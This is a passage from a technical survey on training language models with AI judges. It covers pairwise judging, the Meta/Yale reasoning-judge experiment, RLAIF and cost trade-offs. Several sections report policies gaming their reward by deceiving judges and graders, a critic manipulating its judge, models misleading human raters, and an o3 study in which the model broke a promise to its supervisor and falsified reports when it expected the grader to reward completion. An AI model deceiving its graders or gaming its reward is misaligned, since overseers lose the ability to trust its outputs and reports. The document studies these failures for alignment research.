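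The gap mattered more for training the judge than for using it. Training with the teacher's labels made Qwen3-32B about 10 percentage points more accurate on new answers from the policy. Qwen3-1.7B hardly improved when trained to judge its own answers with labels from the same teacher, and the policy's score fell from 38.8 with the untrained judge to 37.8 with the trained one. The labels showed which solutions were wrong, but the small model apparently couldn't learn to find the errors.

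### One model in both roles

At the extreme, a single model writes the answers, judges them and learns from both tasks. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen3-8B. For each request, the model writes four answers and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is based on its win rate.

The program also rewards the model's verdicts, without using teacher or human labels. It ranks the four answers by their rewards, then gives each verdict +1 if it agrees with the ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. For example, if answer A ranks above answer B and wins three of their four comparisons, the three verdicts for A get +1 and the one for B gets −1.

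In a few dozen training steps, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of Qwen3-32B. Without the reward for consistent verdicts, it reached only 54.5%. This is compatible with the RLLM result, where training the small judge didn't help. The training in RLLM was meant to teach the judge to detect errors it couldn't recognize, while SERL only makes the model apply its existing preferences more consistently, which reduces noise.

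A judge can be consistent without being accurate. If it always preferred the more cheerful answer, it would agree with its own ranking every time and receive the full reward, while the policy grew more and more cheerful. SERL therefore depends on rules that the model can't change, such as swapping the order of the answers. Without the swapping, the judge came to prefer the second answer, and the AlpacaEval result fell to 54.0%.

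The other rule controls length. The program counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and it gives shorter winners more credit. A winner that is 10% longer than the loser earns about 0.91 of a win. When Ou and colleagues removed this rule, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few training steps, compared with about 600 with the rule in place. These safeguards work only against biases that the designers thought of, and nothing in SERL would stop a judge from favoring cheerful answers.

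According to its 2025 technical report, Moonshot AI used a similar stage on a much larger scale for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The model compares its own answers using written rubrics, some of which forbid known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The judge also keeps learning from the policy's new answers to tasks with checkable results. Unlike SERL, this trains the judge on facts from outside the model, although getting better at judging mathematics or code does not necessarily make it better at judging essays. Moonshot also warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

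### A judge for Indian languages

The Indian company Gnani.AI trained a much larger policy against a judge, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage in unusual detail. The policy works in English and eight Indian languages and has about 32 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. The judge, based on Google's Gemma 4, has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, so it is not meaningfully larger than the policy.

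This judge learned from answers prepared in advance, unlike RLLM's judge. Two models each answered requests in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and Google's Gemini Flash marked which answer was better and by how much. These pairs made up almost three-quarters of the judge's 262,834 training examples.

The judge writes its reasoning, gives each answer a helpfulness score and then ranks one above the other, with no ties allowed. A correct ranking earns 4 points. The program deducts points when the scores or the ranking differ from the labels, and half a point when the scores and the ranking contradict each other. An unreadable verdict earns −8, less than any readable one. In 78% of groups, all of the judge's attempts at a comparison picked the same answer, so rewarding only the verdict would have taught it nothing from those groups. The deductions still provide a training signal there.

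The trained judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can separate substance from style, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. Raj and colleagues have not checked the trained judge against the preferences of people who speak Indic languages.

To train the policy, the program arranges 16 rollouts in a ring, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbours. This takes only 16 calls, and each rollout appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancels a constant position bias. But each rollout is compared with only two others, so its reward depends partly on which ones it happens to get, as in *UniCreative*.

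#### What the policy gained and lost

The table compares the policy with the version it started from. Each change is in points on that benchmark's own scale.

| Task | Change |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| MMLU-Pro in Indian languages | +6.3 |
| Following instructions in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |
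| Finding an answer in a given text | −24 to −38 |

Some of the gains may come from the policy finishing more of its answers, since it produced fewer empty or unfinished outputs on most of the benchmarks where the team tracked such outputs.

The largest drop in benchmark score comes mostly from a change in the form of the answers. For example, the earlier version might have answered a question about when a treaty took effect with "1961", while the new one would write "The treaty took effect in 1961." The benchmark counts the extra words as errors, although the right answer still appears about as often as before. Full sentences are reasonable in conversation, but the policy also writes them for a task that calls for a bare phrase.

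The loss in translation is more serious. When the requested language was English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The policy often copied the Indian-language text instead of translating it.

The judge compared answers on helpfulness and did not separately check whether they used the requested script. Raj and colleagues added a script-consistency term to the policy's reward, but it evidently failed to protect translation into English. They don't give the term's exact rule. If it rewarded answers for using the same script as the request, which would suit ordinary conversation, it would have penalised a correct English translation of a Hindi text.

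Program-checked rewards can cause the same kind of failure. Gnani.AI trained its public model on four kinds of checkable task, with no reward for answering in the requested language. After this training, the model answered 91.7% of Indian-language text questions in English, up from 8.7%.

#### Reasoning that the judge never saw

The policy reasons in hidden text before it answers, and the judge reads only the answer. The length of this reasoning drifted during training, because no verdict depended on it directly. Raj and colleagues tried three ways to control it:

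- A bonus for the shortest reasoning in the group cut the average from 6,020 characters to zero. The judge's scores kept improving, so the judge gave no warning.
- A target length, with penalties on both sides, shortened the reasoning by 60% and cost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition.
- A penalty only above a generous limit kept the judge's scores up without pulling the reasoning towards an artificial length. The team adopted this version.

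A policy can change the length of its reasoning far more easily than the quality of its answers, so if the reward includes a bonus for length, training will increase the reward from that bonus before it improves the answers. A length limit avoids this because it adds no reward for length.

#### Attempts at repair

Raj and colleagues also tried to preserve the policy's other skills by making 30% of its training requests mathematics and multiple-choice questions that a program can check. Training drops any group whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, which happens 44% of the time for a question that the policy solves 95% of the time. Between 35% and 49% of the checkable groups were dropped but none of the judged ones, so the checkable questions supplied only about 20% of the training signal. The team stopped the run after 30 steps.

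Learning from the older version of the policy worked better. The judge-trained policy writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities at every position towards those of the older version. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks, while the policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of its gains in programming and mathematics. The training requests contained no translation or text questions, so the repair came from the older version's general behaviour. The training also made the policy slightly worse at following English instructions.

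Gnani.AI released neither the judge-trained policy nor the repaired one. Its public model comes from a separate branch that never trained against the judge.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

J1 and RLLM reward only the verdict or score, so a judge can earn the full reward with bad reasoning. This is rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number, but it is more likely in a choice between two answers, where a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They used pairs for which people had written why they preferred one answer, and had a language model compare those reasons with each judge's critique. When the judge picked the right answer, its critique failed this check 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter judge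 trained only on verdicts.

A critique can differ from one person's reasons and still be sound, so these rates may be too high. But a judge that picks the better essay because of a trivial word choice has learned little that will help it judge other pairs.

Their remedy rewards the judge for a right verdict and adds a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as the human one. A wrong verdict gets no reward, even if the critique is good. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for pairs without one. This second model keeps training as the judge changes, because a fixed version became less accurate during training.

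The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues also found gains from written human reasons.

Wang and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, one with this judge and one with a judge of the same size trained only on verdicts. They used a double-elimination tournament to turn the judges' verdicts into rewards. On Arena-Hard, four outside models preferred the first policy's answers in 52% of comparisons on average and the second's in 39%, with the rest tied. The first policy wrote shorter answers during training, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain its lead.

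## Judges that reason and judges that do not: the Meta and Yale experiment

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether judges that reason before giving a verdict train better policies than judges that answer immediately. Earlier work such as J1 had shown that reasoning makes judges more accurate on benchmarks. In this experiment, the policies trained with reasoning judges scored much higher, but those scores were misleading.

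Most of the experiment serves as a comparison with pairwise judging, because the judges score answers one at a time rather than in pairs. The judges have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the policies have 4 to 8 billion, so most judges are not much larger than the policy, and some are smaller.

### One model in place of the truth

Liu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, to define what counts as a good answer. They called it the "gold-standard judge".

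The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were expensive, so that paper treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard.

The Meta and Yale version has four steps:

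1. The 120B model scores answers from 0 to 9, which gives about 164,000 training examples. A pool of other models wrote these answers.
2. Qwen3 models learn to predict the scores. Non-reasoning judges output only a number. Reasoning judges first learn to imitate the 120B model's written reasoning as well as its scores, then practise with GRPO.
3. The judges supply the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.
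4. The 120B model grades the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

In the GRPO stage, a reasoning judge that predicts a score p when the correct score is s earns

r = 1 − (p − s)² / 81

and an invalid score earns −1. A judge that gives a 5 instead of an 8 still earns 0.89. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly, and the share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

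The same model labels the training data and grades the policies, so a low final grade can't come from different standards in labeling and grading. Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, so both kinds of judge can start from the same weights.

No person rates an answer at any stage of the experiment. The final grades for each policy come from gpt-oss-120b, so they match human preferences only as far as its judgments do.

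### Judges that do not reason

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their grades from the 120B model fell. With larger judges, the 120B model's grades peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With this judge, GRPO's optional penalty for drifting did not help at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

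These judges had looked good before training began. On 738 test examples, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the 120B model was 87.8, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100. On this scale, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The test answers came from the same collection as the judge's training data, not from the policies it would later help to train.

Rubrics raised the agreement but did not stop the hacking. The 120B model wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used them in its own training and when it rewarded the policies. Its agreement rose to 89.7. Rubrics had also raised the same model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before it had any training as a judge, so they contained useful information.

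### Judges that reason

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned high scores from both their training judge and the 120B model. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still led to hacking, though it was less severe than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The high scores also depended on how the judge had learned to reason. Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without showing them the 120B model's reasoning. The policies trained with these judges learned to hack the reward, much like those trained with the non-reasoning judges.

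| Judge | Agreement | Result according to the 120B model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning from GRPO alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning from GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the 120B model | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the 120B model | 89.3 | High scores |

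Agreement on stored answers did not predict these results. The judge with the highest agreement in the table trained policies that hacked it, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement trained high-scoring ones. Two judges with agreement of about 86 had opposite results.

An ordinary reasoning model with no training as a judge was not enough either. With the original Qwen3-4B as the judge, rewards rose quickly, but the policies improved little according to the 120B model.

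### How much reasoning the judge needs

Liu and colleagues also had the 120B model reason at lower effort and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the shorter reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning per judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium added 6.1 points of agreement and used about 157 more tokens. Raising it from medium to high added 3.3 points and used about 780 more tokens.

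Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with the medium-effort judge. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they scored lower than those trained with the high-effort judge. Some of the low-effort judge's weakness may come from its smaller training set. It learned from about a quarter fewer examples than the high-effort judge because Liu and colleagues kept only those where the 120B model reached the same decision at low effort as at high effort.

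### The pairwise version

A smaller experiment used pairwise judges based on Qwen3-8B to train a policy of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B. Each answer's reward was its win rate within its group. The table shows how often each judge chose the same answer as the 120B model.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 120B model's verdicts | 90.0% | 94.8% |

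Reasoning cut the trained judge's errors roughly in half. As in the pointwise experiment, the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, and the reasoning judge produced a policy whose answers the 120B model often preferred to GPT-4o's. Comparing answers therefore did not protect against hacking, at least in this one test. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so Liu and colleagues did not run larger pairwise experiments.

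### What the high scores meant

The top-scoring policies had learned to write answers that deceive language-model judges instead of answers that help the user.

Liu and colleagues found this by reading about 100 answers from one of these policies. The scores had given only an indirect hint. The 120B model's grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and a sudden jump like this can mean that the policy has found a trick. A run that stops after a few hundred steps may end before the policy finds one, so a short run without tricks is weak evidence that a longer run with the same judge will also be free of them.

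The deception also worked on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the requests were different and GPT-4.1 was the grader. The table shows scores in percent, after the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
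| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

The pairwise-trained policy ranked second of 30 models on both parts, and first on both without the style correction. GPT-4.1 rated this 8-billion-parameter model far above itself. From the ranking alone, an evaluator might have concluded that reasoning judges can raise a small model to the level of o3.

The deception worked better in some cases than in others. The pointwise-trained Llama ranked only 17th on the hard prompts, and policies trained from the two Qwen models did not match Llama's results on the benchmark.

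Warnings in the judge's prompt failed too. Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative answers in early trials, so their prompt already told the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. After finding the deception, they rewrote the prompt several times to target it, but the 120B model still failed to detect it.

#### Reading the earlier results again

Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort and access to the 120B model's reasoning are crucial for training strong policies. "Strong" here means highly rated by the 120B model, and the experiment gives no evidence that people would prefer these policies.

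One explanation is that a judge trained on the 120B model's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so a policy that fools the small judge will probably fool the large one. Policies trained against judges that had only GRPO training fooled only their own judge, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that reasoning judges are harder to fool, so simple tricks fail and training continues until the policy produces one that also works on stronger models. The success against GPT-4.1, whose reasoning was not used to train the judges, fits this second explanation. Both may be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

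*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the result as hacking that moved from the training judge to the gold-standard judge, and lists protecting the final grader as an open problem.

### Why another language model is a weak check

The usual test for reward hacking is to grade the policy with a second, stronger judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that this works even if the second judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, because a constant bias can't make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. Such a divergence is therefore a sign of reward hacking.

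Scores that rise together under both judges don't prove that the policy improved. In the reasoning runs, both curves rose because the policy deceived both judges. *Rubric Dropout* itself warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

The Meta and Yale experiment doesn't test the usual precaution of using a final grader from an unrelated model family, because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Arena-Hard also supports Gemini 2.5 as its grader, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. Regrading the same answers with Gemini would have shown whether they also deceive a grader from another company.

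A panel of graders adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a set of pairwise preferences, the nine judges again gave about as much information as two independent judges. Kohli used ordinary examples, whereas training pushes a policy toward answers that judges overrate, so the policy may find the errors that they share.

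*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) graded policies with three frontier models from different families and found much less exploitation when the training judge was stronger, though some remained. The rubric can also cause exploitation. In the same study, strong judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric, while judges without it preferred the original model.

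#### A case with known answers

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked without relying on a judge's opinion. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini policy on competition-style problems. Their judge is weaker than the policy and is given one solution at a time, so this study too serves as a comparison with pairwise judging. The judge is never given the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

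The judge's rewards kept rising, while the policy's true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%. A team without those answers would not have known when to stop training.

Adding an opponent helped. In the debate version, the same model also writes a critique of each solution and is rewarded more when the judge rejects the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. But the critic also tried to manipulate the judge, and in early trials without a length limit it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, which may also cut out useful arguments.

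In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws. For tasks without known answers, they suggest using a more powerful language model as a stand-in for the truth, but the Meta and Yale result shows how that could fail.

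### What human checks would add

Language models graded many of the gains in earlier sections, and in some cases the grader was also the training judge. A benchmark score alone can't rule out that those policies deceived their judges. But this overlap doesn't mean that they did, and most of the gains were far smaller than the jump on Arena-Hard. Raj and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when their judge's scores kept improving as the policy's hidden reasoning disappeared.

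The easiest check is to read a random sample of the final policy's answers. If a fault appears in 3% of answers, a sample of 100 will contain at least one example about 95% of the time. At five minutes per answer, one person can read the sample in a little over eight hours. The policy that Liu and colleagues inspected behaved the same way throughout the sample, so reading a few answers would have shown that something was wrong.

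Ratings from several people can also show whether a judge's scores are reliable. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a language model to rate how harmful its policies' answers were. Its three authors rated 150 of these answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, at what point in training, or what score the judge had given. The judge agreed with the people nearly as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample covered 11 models and a wide range of scores, so it tested the judge on the kind of text that training produces. Raters from outside the research team would have been more convincing.

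A blind comparison between the trained policy and the original model measures the gain more directly. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of four language models favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. The human majority favoured the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. People called far more pairs a tie, but when they chose, they picked the trained policy about 85% of the time, close to the models' 83%. The raters were not experts and the test was small, but the result makes it unlikely that the policy was deceiving the judges on a large scale in that case.

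Researchers can also use human votes to compare judges. For *preference proxy evaluations*, LMArena trained one language model with several reward models and ranked the resulting policies by votes from real users. The same test with reasoning and non-reasoning judges would show which kind trains policies that people prefer, which the Meta and Yale experiment does not establish.

Human checks matter most where judges' ratings differ from people's. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language-model judge rated stories by human writers on 11 qualities. The rank correlation between their ratings exceeded 0.30 for only one quality, elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise. A policy trained on such a judge's surprise ratings would learn almost nothing about what surprises readers.

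Expert writing can serve as a reference when expert readers are too expensive. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write sections of academic papers, then compare them with the human authors' versions. The judges preferred the models' text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. The researchers then adjusted the rubrics until the judges favoured the human text on a set of training papers, and with the new rubrics the judges also favoured it on other papers. This method assumes that the human version is better, which is reasonable for good papers but may be wrong for a particular section. The result also doesn't show that the rubrics reward quality, since they could reward any consistent difference between human and model writing.

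People can be fooled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training the model on a reward based on human preferences did not make it better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and 18.3% for programming. A quick human vote would probably have exposed the deception in the Meta and Yale policies, but catching subtler errors requires people with enough time and knowledge to check the content.

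### Models that follow their grader

Reading a model's answers may not show whether it behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy reads that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. Both copies then write code for ordinary tasks. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

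gap = R(grader prefers the style, users oppose it) − R(users prefer the style, grader opposes it)

A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader more than the users. The documents describe only each side's preferences, not how any model behaves, so they give the model no example to copy.

The researchers applied the test to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and between the grader and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the others. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less.

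A second experiment looked at honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version was more honest than the early one when the documents described a grader that favored honesty, and much less honest when they described one that didn't. Testing only the first condition would have made the late version look safer. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

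Of the four coding evaluations that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely, only two showed a clear rise, and the others gave mixed results. All four stages come from a single run aimed at capabilities, and the method hasn't been applied to a policy trained on a pairwise judge's verdicts about essays or advice. The measure does respond to known cases of cheating, though. When other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

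The Meta and Yale policies may have learned their deception by trial and error, without any internal representation of a judge. Højmark and colleagues measured a broader tendency, which could carry over to new tasks and new graders. Human readers could also miss it, because a model that expects them to reward honesty may answer honestly while it appears to be under evaluation. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring it at intervals during training.

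## Making judging cheap: RLAIF, small writing models and one-token verdicts

A reasoning judge can write hundreds of tokens for a single verdict, and one training step can take thousands of verdicts. The judge may therefore use more computing power than the policy it helps to train. Shorter verdicts and fewer calls to the judge reduce this computation, but they also change what the policy learns.

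### What one training step costs

The compute needed for judging depends on how often the program calls the judge, how many tokens the judge reads and writes per call, and how large the judge is. A training step with 128 requests and eight rollouts for each produces 1,024 rollouts. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the judges wrote an average of 982 tokens per judgment at high reasoning effort and 43 at low effort. The table shows how many tokens a judge would write in one such step at these lengths.

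| Method | Calls | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 0.04 million |
| All pairs, one order | 3,584 | 3.5 million | 0.15 million |
| All pairs, both orders | 7,168 | 7.0 million | 0.31 million |

The length of the verdicts matters more here than the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs in both orders at low effort takes less than a third as many written tokens as pointwise judging at high effort. ArenaRL's tournaments, with 14 matches each judged in both orders, need the same 3,584 calls as comparing all pairs once. The token counts for low and high effort both come from judges that scored single answers, so comparisons may need more tokens.

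The judge also has to read the answers. Each pairwise call contains two, and when all pairs are judged in both orders, each answer appears in 14 calls. If the instructions take up 300 tokens, a request 200 and an answer 500, the judge reads 1.0 million tokens per step for pointwise judging and 10.8 million for all pairs in both orders. A model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes one token after another, so reading takes less time per token. But if each verdict is only one token long, the judge spends nearly all its remaining time reading.

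### Serving the judge efficiently

Prompt caching reduces the number of tokens the judge has to process. The serving program stores the model's intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. A pairwise prompt should therefore start with the instructions and the request, followed by the two answers. Each answer comes first in seven comparisons, and the judge processes it only once for all seven. It still has to process the second answer every time, because the stored results depend on all the text before them. In the example, caching reduces the total from 10.8 million tokens to 4.1 million. Caching takes up memory but doesn't make the verdicts worse.

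Prompt order also matters for rubrics. If the judge checks one criterion per call, the answer should come before the criterion, so that all the calls about that answer share the same opening text.

Many teams run the judge on separate hardware. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. They report a sixfold slowdown for pairwise judging, which would stretch the same run to about a month.

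When the judge and the policy run on separate hardware, each can sit idle while the other works. If judging takes two minutes of a six-minute step and doesn't overlap with other work, the policy's processors wait for two minutes and the judge's for four. Starting to judge before the whole batch is ready can reduce this idle time. Rollouts differ in length, so the judge can compare the first two finished answers in a group while the policy is still writing the others.

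Comparing all pairs suits this arrangement because no comparison depends on the result of another. ArenaRL's tournament has to finish the anchor matches before it can seed the first round, and has to finish each round before starting the next. The tournament needs half as many calls as comparing all pairs in both orders, but it may take longer if there is enough hardware to run all the pairwise comparisons at once.

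The policy can also write the next batch while the judge evaluates the previous one. This keeps both sets of processors busy, but each update uses answers from a slightly older version of the policy, which can make training less stable.

### RLAIF: moving the judge's work to before training

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared training on AI feedback (RLAIF) with training on human feedback (RLHF). They avoided calling a large judge during training by having a large language model, which they call the labeller, compare pairs of stored answers in advance. They then trained a small scalar reward model on the labeller's preferences and used that model to train the policy.

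The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the labeller's next token should be "1" or "2". The program reads the probabilities of these two tokens and rescales them so they add up to one. It does this for both orders of the answers and averages the results.

Suppose the labeller gives answer A a 30% chance of being better when A comes first and a 90% chance when A comes second. Both verdicts favour the second position, so counting them would give a tie. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A 60%, a slight preference. The reward model learns to predict this 60% rather than a certain win for A.

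In the best prompt for summaries, the labeller first writes a short explanation, and the program then reads the probabilities. Explanations raised agreement with people by at most 1.4 percentage points when the prompt contained no examples. Averaging over 16 explanations sampled with some randomness lowered agreement on summaries from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. An explanation can also make the probabilities less informative, because a judge that has just written that A is better will give A a probability close to 100%, however close the two answers were.

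The RLAIF policies did about as well as those trained on human preferences. People preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the model it started from in 71% of comparisons, and the RLHF policy's in 73%. Corrected for length, the figures were 59% and 61%.

Lee and colleagues estimated that one comparison, including both orders, would cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with human labellers. Each call to the AI labeller used 830 input tokens and only 61 output tokens, so input accounted for about 87% of the GPT-4 price. Labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries in their dataset would take 184,000 calls, as many as all-pairs judging in the earlier example would make in 26 training steps.

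#### How large the labeller must be

Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model as labellers of summaries. The last column shows how often the labeller preferred the same position after the two summaries swapped places.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position twice |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% |

The smallest labeller, which was the same size as the policy, almost always favoured the second position when it was inconsistent. Yet people still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeller. Correcting for length brought both figures to 59%.

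One likely reason is that the reward model averages out random errors in its training labels. A reward model trained on the smallest labeller's preferences agreed with people 66.4% of the time, more often than the labeller did, although the two were measured on different samples.

The more accurate reward model again did not produce the better policy. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from a minimal prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for an explanation. The first reward model agreed with people more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the policy trained with the second in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after the correction for length.

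#### When the reward model goes stale

Like the fixed judge in RLLM, a distilled reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Retraining it on newly labelled answers would help, but the extra labelling would offset some of the savings. Their trained policies often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of summaries, possibly because the reward model scored such summaries higher. The researchers removed these characters before showing the summaries to people.

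They also trained a policy without a reward model, using the extra-small PaLM 2's probability-weighted score from 1 to 10 for each summary as the reward. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after the correction for length, people preferred this policy to the one whose reward model was trained on the same labeller's preferences.

Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids the information lost in distillation and the reward model going stale. However, the direct version scored answers singly while the distilled version learned from pairs, so the test changed two things at once. Distilling this labeller also saved little compute during training, because the reward model was the same size and direct scoring needs only one token. Distillation is worthwhile when the labeller is much larger than the reward model or has to reason at length.

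### Chinese greetings from a 7-billion-parameter model

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, compared a trained reward model with a prompted judge for training Qwen2.5-7B to write short Chinese greetings, such as New Year wishes. The prompted judge reads one greeting at a time and marks it good (1) or bad (0), so it is included here as a comparison with pairwise judges.

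Several language-model agents produced the preference data for the reward model. One listed a greeting's strengths, another listed its weaknesses, a third weighed the two lists, and a fourth checked the decision. From 10,000 user requests, this process yielded 7,896 pairs, each with a better and a worse greeting.

The judge's prompt came from a contest between two models. A generator wrote subtly bad greetings, and a detector tried to recognise them. The generator changed its strategy when the detector succeeded, and when the detector failed, its instructions changed. The detector also learned from mistakes on real greetings with known labels. Its final instructions became the judge's prompt.

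Trained evaluators then rated greetings from each policy. The table shows the share they found acceptable.

| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Example greetings | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Examples, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Examples, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Judge alone | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Training with the reward model alone did not converge. Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives better quality, but they compare training with the judge alone to training on examples and then with the reward model. When both policies started from the same examples, the reward model scored slightly higher. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per test and a margin of error of about 2 points, so neither difference is reliable.

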